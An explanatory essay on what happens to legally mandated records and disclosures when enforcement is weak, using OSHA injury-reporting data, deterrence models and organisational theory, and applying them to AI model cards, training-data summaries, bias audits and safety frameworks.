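# What Mandated Documentation Becomes When Almost Nobody Enforces It

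## What is a documentation mandate, and what counts as almost no enforcement?

A documentation mandate is a legal duty to keep a record, file a report or publish a statement. It differs from a duty to change conduct, such as a rule that orders a factory to fit a guard on a saw. A documentation mandate would instead order the factory to record every injury the saw causes. Governments impose these mandates in workplace safety, food, lending, medicine, privacy, pollution and supply chains, and since 2021 New York City, California and the European Union have also written them for artificial intelligence. Many of these rules come with very few inspectors. The obvious worry for AI is that companies will comply by producing documents from which nobody learns much, and the older mandates offer decades of evidence on whether that happens.

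### Keeping, filing and publishing

American rules on workplace injuries contain all three duties. Most employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of every work-related injury serious enough to need more than first aid. Large workplaces, and medium-sized ones in certain industries, must also file a yearly summary of the log with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. Employers must post that summary on site from February through April each year.

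The duties differ in who can notice a problem. The employer keeps the log and must show it to employees and government agencies when the rules require, but somebody usually has to ask. Agency staff can tell from their desks whether an employer has submitted its summary. Anyone who walks past the notice board can see whether the summary is posted, and a worker who lost a finger at work that year can see that a total of zero is wrong.

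### Why legislators choose paper

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) makes a case for documentation mandates. A regulator can prescribe equipment or procedures, which works when firms are similar and their technology changes slowly. It can also prescribe results, which works when they can be measured at reasonable cost. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, neither works well, and the best remaining option may be to require firms to analyse their own risks, write a plan and keep records of following it.

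American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry processors to list the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they could control them, set their own limits and keep extensive records. Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals requires less, since facilities must look for ways to use fewer of them but need not adopt any. In one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had found. That is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported, and the state designed the planning to find projects that made economic sense for the facilities anyway.

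In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, and argued that such mandates are politically hard to resist. A mandate lets a legislator visibly act on a problem without spending public money. The businesses that bear the burden seldom fight it, because they prefer disclosure to harsher rules. When a disclosure fails, people conclude that it needs more detail.

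A scholar who reviewed their later book in The Regulatory Review thought they overreached in their broader verdict that mandated disclosure regularly fails, and ignored many cases where it seems to work. Much of their evidence also concerns borrowers and patients who cannot absorb what lenders and doctors hand them. Enforcement probably matters more for whether the people writing the disclosures bother to be accurate. The political explanation is relevant here because a legislature that chose disclosure partly because it was cheap has little reason to pay for inspectors.

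### Four ways for a document to fail

Non-filing is the failure to produce a required document at all. An outsider can find it by comparing a list of the organisations that owe a document with a list of those that filed. It is the easiest failure to detect because the comparison takes no expertise and no access to anyone's premises. The hard part is finding out who owes what. OSHA had no complete register of employers who owed it a summary, so its staff matched filings against a commercial business database to find probable offenders. Under OSHA's rule, a missing summary never means a year without injuries, because an employer with no injuries must still file a summary of zeros. Other rules let each organisation decide whether it is covered. The result is null compliance, in which nobody can treat a missing document as a breach.

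Boilerplate is text that meets a requirement in form but is generic enough to fit almost any organisation. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, measured it in English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries. They identified four-word phrases that were extremely common among reports from the same country, excluding those that regulation probably dictated. A report's boilerplate score is the percentage of its words in sentences containing at least one of the remaining phrases. Companies with lower scores tended to have more liquid shares and more analysts following them, so the score seems to reflect something investors care about, although they were reluctant to call the link causal.

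The method needs many comparable documents, and it cannot replace a reader who knows what a good answer would look like, and such readers are scarce. Several countries require companies to describe how they look for slavery in their supply chains. *Judging by the Rules* (2025) reports that companies have published more than 80,000 of these statements, many of them vague and promotional, and presents a small language model trained to check them against the legal criteria. Tools of this kind should make boilerplate much easier to find, but they judge only what a statement contains.

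Misreporting means making a specific false or incomplete statement in a required document, whether deliberately or by mistake. Reading the document rarely reveals it, so someone usually has to repeat the measurement. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of foods in 1994, it found that the vitamin A and C content was misstated on 48% of the products. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless gave up random sampling, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A cheaper approach is to look for implausible figures. OSHA flags some employers whose injury rates are below their industry's average, but a low rate doesn't prove misreporting, since the workplace might really be safe.

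Decoupling is a gap between the practice an organisation describes on paper and its actual practice. It is usually the failure that takes the most work to detect, because much of the document can be accurate. The committee and the policy can exist, and the review form can be signed, while the product ships regardless. To detect this, an outsider would need internal records or staff willing to talk. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of research, describes companies that set up responsible-AI roles, committees and documentation processes, and warns that these become symbolic if they do not shape product decisions. It suggests that this may already be happening. Decoupling sometimes overlaps with misreporting, as when a firm claims yearly training it never holds. A firm that faithfully follows a useless policy is not decoupling.

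### Enforcement in numbers

Agencies tend to report how much work they have done. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) quotes the Federal Trade Commission's report that, in enforcing fur and textile labeling rules in fiscal 1966, it inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases. Stigler complained that such reports include no criterion for judging them. The totals mean little unless we also know how many plants there were and how many broke the rules.

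Three ratios and one yes-or-no question are a better way to judge whether a mandate has almost no enforcement. OSHA's handling of the injury summary is a worked example, using figures from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Measure | What it captures | The injury summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections per covered organisation | The chance of a visit | 33,393 inspections in fiscal 2019 among about 8 million workplaces, or 0.4% |
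| Citations per breach | The chance that a breach leads to a formal finding | 255 citations from December 2017 to September 2019; OSHA suspected nearly 220,000 employers of not filing in 2019 alone |
| Average penalty | The cost of a formal finding | No fine if the employer had not filed but could produce a paper copy during the inspection |
| Content checks | Whether anyone tests the document as well as looking for it | 96 of the 3,022 workplaces on the fiscal 2019 target list were there because their injury rates looked too low |

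The inspection rate somewhat overstates enforcement, because an inspector on site may not look at the paperwork. Compliance officers in three of the seven OSHA offices that GAO interviewed said they did not always find out whether an employer had filed.

These quantities feed a standard formula from the economics of crime. In Stigler's version the expected punishment is, as a first approximation,

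expected penalty = p × F

where p is the probability of punishment and F is its size. A 1-in-10 chance of a $1,000 fine gives an expected penalty of $100.

For the injury summary, 255 citations against 220,000 suspects puts p at roughly 0.1%. The citations accumulated over nearly two years, which lowers the yearly chance, but some suspects may not have had to file, which raises it. If every citation had carried a $10,000 fine, skipping the summary would have cost an employer about $12 on average. The chance of at least one punishment in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so at this rate an employer who never filed for ten years would still face only about a 1% chance of being cited.

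The formula makes p and F interchangeable. This makes large fines attractive, because raising a fine costs almost nothing, while raising the chance of detection means hiring people. However, Scholz (1997) reported that safety improves in plants after OSHA penalises them, and that the size of the penalty has little effect. This may be because a penalty works mainly by getting managers' attention. If so, a rule with a large maximum fine and no inspectors may achieve less than the formula predicts.

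In Coglianese and Lazer's model, P₁ is the expected penalty for writing no plan, and P₂ is the expected penalty for writing a plan and not carrying it out. An agency that checks only whether plans exist sets P₁ above zero but leaves P₂ close to zero, which gives some firms a reason to write plans they do not intend to carry out.

"Almost no enforcement" here means that the expected penalty for ignoring the duty is smaller than the cost of producing an honest document, and that nobody routinely checks the content against the facts. OSHA's injury summary in those years met the second condition and, for most employers, very likely the first.

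F varies widely across AI rules. Breaching the EU AI Act's transparency provisions can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. California's AB 2013, a law on training data, names no enforcement agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. We can't judge how much either maximum matters without knowing p.

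### The AI documents

Five kinds of document matter here. Developers or employers publish the first four, and the incident report goes to a public authority.

- A model card, or system card, is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its uses, limits, tests and risks. Developers began writing them voluntarily, and some laws now require part of the content.
- A training-data summary describes the material on which a developer trained a model, including its sources and whether it contains personal or copyrighted data. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post one on their websites, in no fixed format. The EU AI Act requires one from providers of general-purpose models, who must follow a template from the European Commission.
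- A bias audit tests whether a tool that scores or ranks people produces different results for different groups, such as men and women. New York City requires employers that use such tools in hiring to obtain an independent audit every year and publish a summary.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required them from the largest developers since 1 January 2026.
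- An incident report notifies an authority of a serious event involving an AI system. SB 53 creates this duty too, for what it calls critical safety incidents.

### How far the comparison carries

Evidence from factories and food labels transfers unevenly to these documents, partly because the number of organisations differs. Hundreds of thousands of employers owe OSHA a summary. OSHA officials told GAO that some of them may not know about the rule, some wrongly think it does not apply to them, and some had trouble with the website. There was also confusion among workplaces that did not have to file, which supplied about a quarter of the data. None of this is a plausible excuse for the dozen companies that write safety frameworks. They have lawyers and policy staff, and journalists, researchers and competitors read what they publish, so a missing framework would probably be noticed within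 weeks. A high rate of non-filing among small employers therefore predicts little about the leading AI developers, but a good deal more about bias audits, where the duty falls on ordinary employers.

Outsiders also have fewer ways to check documents when there are only a few of them. The boilerplate measure works by comparing thousands of reports, and an injury rate looks suspicious only against an industry average. Twelve frameworks are too few for such comparisons, so somebody who knows the field has to read each one.

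The other large difference is in what the documents describe. A laboratory can measure vitamin C, and an injury either happened or did not, even if employers argue about which ones count. Much of a safety framework consists of contested judgements that another measurement would not settle, such as whether a safeguard is good enough or a risk is acceptable. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, AI development is a field where firms differ, technology changes quickly and outcomes are hard to measure. These conditions give a planning mandate its strongest justification, but they also leave outsiders with the least to check the plans against.

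Some AI documents are closer to the older kind. For example, another auditor with the same data could recompute the ratios in a bias audit. A training-data summary also makes factual claims, but outsiders who can only query the finished model struggle to test them. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it, and can also produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. Regulators could demand the data itself, but they would need people able to examine it, and Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few if any AI experts. Even the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which employ many scientists, found it too costly to verify food labels at scale.

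The reasoning about incentives transfers best, because an AI company can weigh p and F as well as a meat processor can, though reputation matters more to its decision. This suggests that among the most prominent developers, missing documents will be less common, and vague or inaccurate documents, or ones decoupled from practice, will be a bigger problem.

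## Why would a firm write the document but not mean it?

A firm that owes a document has three options. It can file nothing, which costs it nothing at first. It can file boilerplate at a cost b. Or it can file an accurate record at a cost a, which is larger than b because someone has to collect the facts. Suppose the regulator notices a missing document with probability p and fines the firm F, and notices false or empty content with probability q and fines it G. A firm that cares only about money then compares three expected costs:

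- filing nothing: pF
- filing boilerplate: b + qG
- filing an accurate record: a

Filing boilerplate costs a firm less than filing nothing when b + qG < pF, where b is the cost of the boilerplate, qG is the expected fine for its content, and pF is the expected fine for a missing document. It also costs less than an accurate record, at cost a, when the expected fine for its content is smaller than the savings, or qG < a − b. If the regulator hardly ever checks content, qG is close to zero, and the first condition is roughly b < pF.

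Suppose an accurate record costs a firm $100,000 to produce and boilerplate costs $5,000. A firm that files nothing has a 50% chance of a $20,000 penalty, while one that files boilerplate has a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 penalty. On average, filing nothing costs $10,000 and filing boilerplate costs $5,100, so a firm that wants to minimize its costs files boilerplate.

An accurate record costs the firm less than boilerplate only if qG, the expected penalty for a bad document, exceeds $95,000. With G at $100,000, inspectors would have to catch 95% of bad documents. With G at $1,000,000, they would have to catch 9.5%, which is still 95 times the original rate. But filing nothing would still cost only $10,000, so at the higher G the firm would stop filing once q passed 0.5%. The accurate record becomes the cheapest choice only if F, the penalty for filing nothing, also rises above $200,000.

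| Rule | Nothing | Boilerplate | Accurate record | The firm files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $10,000 | $5,100 | $100,000 | Boilerplate |
| G = $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $100,000 | Boilerplate |
| G = $1,000,000, q = 10% | $10,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
| G = $1,000,000, q = 10%, F = $250,000 | $125,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 | Accurate record |
| Starting point, but p = 0.1% | $20 | $5,100 | $100,000 | Nothing |

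The last row roughly describes an employer who owed OSHA an injury summary. A leading AI developer is closer to the top row, because outsiders would soon notice if its safety framework were missing.

The cost a includes more than clerical work, since an honest record can hurt the firm that writes it. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer who admits to training on copyrighted or personal data risks lawsuits far more serious than the penalty for saying nothing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite an American law that makes about 6,600 colleges publish yearly crime statistics. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes finds more of them, so it looks more dangerous than a negligent one.

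A firm can use boilerplate only when the rule accepts prose. If the rule requires a number, the easy choice is to report a wrong one, which is riskier because someone might measure the same thing again.

Inspectors may also wrongly penalise accurate records. If they do so with probability r, a firm gains from honesty only when (q − r)G > a − b. The value of r is probably small for an injury count. But when the record is a judgement, such as whether a safeguard is good enough, inspectors may fault careful and careless firms about equally often. Then q − r is close to zero, and even a large fine may not make the careful document worth writing.

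### Deterrence, and firms that obey anyway

The model's logic comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. On this view, a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the trade-off in Stigler's formula has no limit, and the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily. Becker noticed that Anglo-Saxon countries had done something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He gave a political explanation, which was that cutting detection saves money immediately and has no obvious drawback.

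He also gave reasons for doubt. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe. Studies of seven felonies found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. This agrees with what Scholz reported about OSHA penalties, though felonies such as robbery are very different from paperwork violations.

A harder problem for the deterrence account is that firms seem to obey more than it predicts. The economist Winston Harrington addressed this puzzle in 1988, and a later paper, *Regulatory Dealing*, describes it in three parts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues a violator, even after observing the violation. When it does, the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. Firms still comply a significant portion of the time.

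Harrington's answer was that agencies keep track of past violations. In his model, a firm caught by an inspector moves into a group that faces more inspections and heavier penalties, and firms in that group comply to get out of it. Getting caught therefore means a period of closer scrutiny as well as a fine, so G in the three-choice model can be much larger than the fine in the statute.

*Regulatory Dealing* proposes instead that the agency tolerates some breaches in order to get more compliance elsewhere. An inspector might overlook a late form from a firm that repairs its machines. If that is common, poor paperwork could partly reflect what agencies accept in exchange for better conduct, and filing rates would be a bad measure of what the agency achieves. A more mundane possibility is that the averages mix trivial breaches, which agencies ignore and firms commit freely, with serious ones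 that carry a credible threat of punishment.

Enforcement can change what firms do even when most of them already obey the law. Shimshack and Ward (2007) studied American water pollution rules, where compliance was already high, and found that enforcement significantly increased how far plants went beyond what the law required. Part of their explanation is that a plant cannot control its discharges exactly, so it leaves a safety margin. I would not expect the same margin in documents, because a firm controls exactly what it files.

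### Documents as ceremony

Economists tend to treat a low q as a budget problem. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave a reason for it to stay low even when checking is cheap. In their account, many offices, policies and procedures exist because outsiders expect any proper organisation to have them, and having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. The expected procedures are general and the work is particular, so the two often conflict, and a manager who insisted on matching them would mostly create a public record of failures. Organisations therefore decouple the procedures from the work. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates.

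Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies cooperate in this by accepting credentials and stated goals at face value, because trusting an organisation is more stable than inspecting it. Meyer and Rowan noticed that American federal authorities usually evaluated programmes they only partly controlled, and seldom those they fully controlled, apparently because officials understood that an evaluation can harm a programme.

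Meyer and Rowan did not consider any of this fraud. People who assume each other's good faith often make things work informally. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the arrangement is good for society overall. They expected it mainly where outsiders struggle to judge the output, such as in schools and research and development units. An AI developer is a mixed case, since customers can judge a model's usefulness much more easily than its safety.

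The theory is hard to refute because almost any gap between paper and practice fits it, and it is vague about who decides. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. The three-choice model assumes a single decision-maker, which large companies often lack, so a compliance team can write a sincere policy that the engineers never read.

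Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that researchers had paid too little attention to a more common and more consequential form of decoupling, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the policy does not serve its purpose. In the model, such a firm spends the full $100,000 and files an accurate record of a procedure that protects nobody. Bromley and Powell warn that monitoring activities whose effects are hard to see makes organisations more complex, keeps them in perpetual reform and often diverts resources from their core goals. Stricter enforcement of a documentation mandate would not fix the gap between means and ends, and could make it worse.

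### Paper as a legal defence

Besides avoiding a fine for not having the document, a firm can use it to reduce its liability for misconduct. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, examined American rules that reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure, such as a conduct code and a programme to enforce it. Firms can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether it worked. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they do not. The federal sentencing guidelines stated that failing to prevent an offence did not by itself prove a programme ineffective. That is reasonable, since good programmes miss things too, but it rules out the most obvious test, which is whether an offence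 happened.

If this legal protection is worth s = $8,000 a year, the boilerplate in the example has a net cost of $5,100 − $8,000 = −$2,900, so the firm writes it even if nobody ever checks for missing documents. As long as courts cannot distinguish a real programme from a copy, the accurate record earns the same $8,000, so the difference in net cost between the two doesn't change. Krawiec adds that companies sincerely committed to the law have to buy the same apparatus, because lacking it would count against them when something goes wrong.

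*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) argues that judges helped to create this reward. Employers responded to discrimination law with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Managers and lawyers came to treat these as signs of compliance, and eventually judges did too, inferring that an employer had not discriminated because the procedures existed. This process, in which organisations shape the meaning of the law that is supposed to govern them, is called legal endogeneity. The paper analyses a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and finds that this deference grew over time, though employers' procedures may also have improved over those decades. Deference was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout, which would be surprising if judges were simply rewarding good procedures. *Structure, Agency, and Working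 Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research.

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related habit among auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's control systems and looked less at the work itself, partly because systems leave a trail that an outsider can follow. Such an audit can raise p to nearly 1 without changing q.

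### Can disclosure work?

The theories above explain bad documents by the writer's incentives. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure would fail even with willing writers, because mandates are vague or impossibly detailed and the facts may be expensive to assemble. They quote a legal scholar's remark that the Federal Reserve's own pamphlets on complying with a lending rule did not comply with it. Unwilling writers can fall short even more easily. When health plans had to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen care, and more often they described the payments as rewards for quality. Such firms run little risk, because most omissions don't harm anyone badly enough to provoke a lawsuit. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "cannot be fixed". If he is right, raising q would produce accurate documents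 that still do not help their readers.

The best-known defence is *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who analysed 18 transparency policies. As Shen and colleagues summarise the book, it also reports that disclosure frequently fails or backfires, but that it can succeed when readers change their behaviour because of the information and the organisation responds by changing its own in the direction the policy intended. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window probably works this way, because diners see it while choosing where to eat and restaurants lose customers over a bad one. An inspector also assigns the grade, so the restaurant cannot fall back on boilerplate.

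The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence is mostly about borrowers and patients. The main readers of many of the AI documents will be regulators, researchers and journalists, for whom overload matters less and accuracy matters more.

Another argument for optimism does not depend on a mandate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made it in separate papers in 1981. Imagine ten firms whose products are worth $1, $2 and so on up to $10. Customers cannot tell them apart, so they pay the average, $5.50. The firm with the $10 product gains by proving its quality. The average of the other nine then falls to $5, so the firm with the $9 product proves its quality too. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, and customers can treat silence as a sign of low quality.

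This depends on customers being able to verify claims. If the firm with the $1 product can also advertise $10 without consequences, the advertisement carries no information and the process never starts. Proof must also be cheap. If it costs $1.75, the bottom four firms stay silent. In the three-choice model, verifiability is q. The regulator need not supply all of it, because customers and competitors can check some claims. Shen and colleagues mention that the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for misleading claims about pomegranate juice while the Federal Trade Commission investigated POM's own health claims.

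A mandate can even make disclosure less informative. Without a mandate, readers count a firm's silence against it. If the mandate allows boilerplate, every firm files something, and readers can draw the same inference only by treating vague text as silence. Under null compliance, they cannot draw it at all.

### What each account predicts when enforcement falls

In the worked example, the firm stops filing when p drops below about 26%. The other accounts predict something different, and it matters whether the regulator stops looking for missing documents or stops checking what filed documents contain.

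| Account | Regulator stops chasing missing documents (p falls) | Regulator stops checking content (q falls) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | Firms stop filing once pF is below the cost of boilerplate | Honest filers switch to boilerplate or wrong figures; firms already filing boilerplate change nothing |
| Agencies with memories | Filing declines slowly, as firms learn that a bad record no longer brings scrutiny | Accuracy declines slowly, for the same reason |
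| Ceremony | Firms keep filing, because customers, investors and peers expect it | Little changes, because the content was already detached from practice |
| Legal defence | Firms keep filing for as long as courts reward the document | Content follows whatever judges accept |
| Unusable disclosure | Fewer documents, and readers decide no worse than before | Readers' decisions do not change |
| Informed readers | Good performers keep disclosing, and silence looks bad | Accuracy survives only where readers can check claims themselves |

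Filing rates alone cannot distinguish between these accounts. If firms keep filing after the inspectors leave, that fits both the ceremony and legal-defence accounts, as well as a slow decline that is not yet visible. Studies that measured the underlying facts independently, ideally before and after the change, provide more useful evidence. If accuracy falls while filing holds steady, that favours deterrence acting through q. If accuracy was poor all along and does not change, decoupling is the better explanation.

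## What happens to injury records when filing is rarely checked?

OSHA's injury records are a good place to look for that kind of evidence. Researchers can compare employers' records with separate records of claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for work injuries. Auditors have estimated how many employers file, and OSHA's enforcement has both weakened and strengthened over the past 15 years.

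### Which records employers owe

Many more employers must keep injury records than must send them in. The thresholds below for the yearly summary come from Solomon's *Fast Approaching Deadline OSHA Injury and Illness Data Due March 2 2026* and apply to the most recent deadline.

| Record | Contents | Who must make it | When it goes to OSHA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form 300 | A log with one line per injury or illness | Most employers with more than ten workers | Yearly, from workplaces with 100 or more employees in the most hazardous industries |
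| Form 301 | A fuller report on each case in the log | The same employers | Yearly, from the same workplaces as Form 300 |
| Form 300A | The year's totals | The same employers | Yearly, from most workplaces with 250 or more employees, and from those with 20 to 249 in listed industries |
| Severe-injury report | A death, hospital admission, amputation or lost eye | Every employer, however small | Within 8 hours for a death and 24 hours for the rest |

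Employers must record a case within seven days of learning about it and keep the forms for five years. OSHA's 2016 filing rule required large workplaces to submit all three forms, but the agency never put the requirement for Forms 300 and 301 into effect and removed it in 2019. A version of that requirement returned in January 2024. Since 2015, employers have had to report even a single hospital admission to OSHA. Before that, they had to report only deaths and accidents that put at least three workers in hospital.

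### How many employers file

GAO estimated how many workplaces owed a summary by adding up the Census Bureau's yearly counts for the size and industry groups that met OSHA's criteria. It then compared that total with the number of covered workplaces in OSHA's filings.

| Year of data | Workplaces that owed a summary | Workplaces that filed | Share filing | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
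| 2016 | 451,000 | 159,000 | 35% | 292,000 |
| 2017 | 454,000 | 189,000 | 42% | 265,000 |
| 2018 | 459,000 | 212,000 | 46% | 247,000 |
| All three | 1,364,000 | 560,000 | 41% | 804,000 |

GAO cautions that these estimates alone cannot establish whether anyone broke the law. The Census counts employees in one week of March, while OSHA's rule applies to any workplace that reached the threshold at some point in the year, so the estimate misses some seasonal employers. In the other direction, GAO dropped roughly 90,000 filings for technical reasons such as a missing industry code, and some of them probably came from workplaces that owed a summary. The 2016 figure is the least reliable because OSHA did not make employers file retroactively for that year in states that run their own workplace safety agencies. This may explain part of the rise from 35% to 42%.

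Truthout's *Roughly Half of Workplaces Have Not Filed Required Injury and Illness Reports*, an article by the investigative newsroom Reveal, gives a different figure for 2016, reporting that about 60% of the workplaces expected to file did so. Reveal may have included filings from workplaces that did not need to file. For 2017 and 2018, the article cites an OSHA official's court statements that fewer than half of about 463,000 workplaces filed, which agrees with GAO.

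The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (2023), in *COVID-19*, an audit of warehouse safety, put non-filing at an average of 59% for 2016 to 2020. GAO's three years also average 59%. The averages match either because non-filing rose again after 2018 or, as seems likelier, because the two offices counted differently. OSHA told GAO that by early May 2020 it had about 228,000 summaries for 2019, already more than GAO had counted for 2018.

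Non-filing varied by industry. The Office of Inspector General found that 16% of warehouses failed to file, compared with 46% of online retailers required to file. OSHA inspected 67 Amazon sites that counted as online retail, each with at least 250 employees, and none had submitted injury data. Reveal could not find McDonald's or Home Depot in the 2016 filings, although inconsistent company names made the search difficult.

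### An expected penalty of sixteen cents

The earlier estimate of the expected penalty for skipping a summary used an invented $10,000 fine. Real fines were much smaller. Truthout reports that OSHA had issued 259 citations for failing to file, with fines totalling $127,000, or about $490 each. GAO's count of 255 covers the filing deadlines for all three years in the table, which gives

expected penalty = (255 ÷ 804,000) × $490 ≈ $0.16

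An employer who skipped a filing therefore faced an average penalty of about 16 cents, less than the price of a stamp.

The inputs do not match perfectly. GAO's 804,000 is a count of missing filings by workplace, while its 255 is a count of citations to employers, some of whom own many workplaces. The missing filings come from the whole country, including the 21 states where state agencies enforce the rules for private employers and can issue their own citations. The average fine comes from Reveal's slightly different count, which ends on a different date. Replacing GAO's estimate with OSHA's own lists of suspected non-filers for the same years, about 697,000 in total, gives 18 cents. If only half of the 804,000 were real breaches and state agencies collected as much in fines as OSHA did, the result would rise to only about 62 cents.

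About 41% of employers filed, though almost none would have if they cared only about fines. Filing takes little work for an employer that already keeps a log, and some employers may file because the law requires it. Others may overestimate the risk of not filing because the maximum fine is far higher than the typical one.

Filing can also make an inspection more likely, because OSHA uses the summaries to choose workplaces with high injury rates for comprehensive inspections. Of almost 239,000 suspected non-filers, OSHA put 750 on its fiscal 2019 inspection list, and it inspected about a quarter of all the workplaces on that list. At that rate, a suspected non-filer had less than a 0.1% chance of a visit under this programme. Employers with dangerous workplaces had good reason not to file, and if many didn't, the filings make American workplaces look safer than they are.

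### Errors in the records that exist

OSHA rarely checks the injury records that employers file. Its last self-initiated audit of the data, in 2009, covered records from 2006. From 2009 to 2012 it ran a national inspection programme on recordkeeping, and Kathleen Fagan and Michael Hodgson of OSHA later reported the results in the *Journal of Safety Research*. Inspectors found recordkeeping violations at close to half of the sites they visited, according to a summary of those results in an Office of Inspector General audit, *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018). OSHA does not choose sites for such programmes at random, so the rate among all employers could be quite different. A violation can also be as trivial as an unsigned form.

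In *Employer Recordkeeping and Injury Reporting*, Wuellner and Bonauto (2014) interviewed 110 record keepers in Washington State and found that 90% did not comply with the recordkeeping rules. Breaking a single rule counted as noncompliance, so this does not mean that 90% of employers were hiding injuries.

Matching records gives a better measure of missing injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 230,000 workplaces a year and asks them to report injuries using OSHA's definitions. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Establishment Characteristics in Injury Underreporting*, linked nine years of Washington workers' compensation claims to the survey. They estimated that employers had reported about 70% of the claims that belonged in it, though all of these injuries had been documented well enough to support an insurance claim. The survey may well have missed a larger share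 of the injuries that never led to a claim.

Many employers had no log to copy from, although every workplace in the BLS survey must keep one for the survey year, even if OSHA normally exempts it, and BLS sends the forms in advance. *National SOII Respondent Follow-Up Survey* (Rogers, 2019) reports on 1,852 interviews that the research company Westat conducted with workplaces that had answered the 2013 survey. After weighting, 43% said they kept OSHA logs, 44% said they did not, and 13% did not know. The share that said they kept logs was 41% for small workplaces, 71% for medium-sized ones and 85% for large ones.

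The national figure includes many workplaces that had to keep a log only because BLS had selected them. The shares were higher in some sectors where every employer with more than ten workers must keep one, such as manufacturing (74%) and construction (70%), though the share in wholesale trade was only 42%. An earlier survey in Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington had similar results. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, a later study of hospital admissions in Michigan, cites that survey as showing that fewer than half of the employers who had to keep a log did so.

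Westat also tested whether record keepers understood the rules by describing injuries and asking how they would record them. In one case, a worker sprained an ankle on a Friday, the doctor advised two days off, and the worker returned on Monday as scheduled. The correct entry is a recordable injury with two days away from work, because OSHA counts calendar days. Only 56% said the injury was recordable. Of those, 54% wrongly said it involved no days away, and 78% of the rest gave the right number. At most about a fifth of workplaces (0.56 × 0.46 × 0.78) would have recorded the sprain correctly.

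A broken arm was an easier case. The only complication was that the worker had used personal health insurance instead of workers' compensation, but only 61% knew that the injury belonged in the log.

Some of the totals are hard to believe. The Office of Inspector General found 195 warehouses and online retailers, each with 100 to 1,935 employees, that reported no injuries or illnesses in their 2020 summaries. OSHA could have found them by sorting a spreadsheet of the summaries. Warehouses averaged 4.8 cases per 100 workers that year. If cases occurred independently at that rate, a warehouse with 100 workers would have a year without any about 0.8% of the time (e^−4.8), and one with 1,935 workers essentially never would. Some of the zeros are probably genuine, because warehouses differ in how dangerous they are and online retail has lower injury rates.

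### Severe injuries

The duty to report severe injuries within 24 hours should be harder to neglect, because a hospital admission is memorable and the rule covers every employer. Employers reported 23,282 severe injuries and 4,185 deaths between January 2015 and April 2017. But in 2016 David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, estimated, partly from comparisons with state compensation claims, that employers were failing to report perhaps 50% or more of severe injuries. He thought that many small and medium-sized employers had never heard of the rule, and that others saw little downside to ignoring it.

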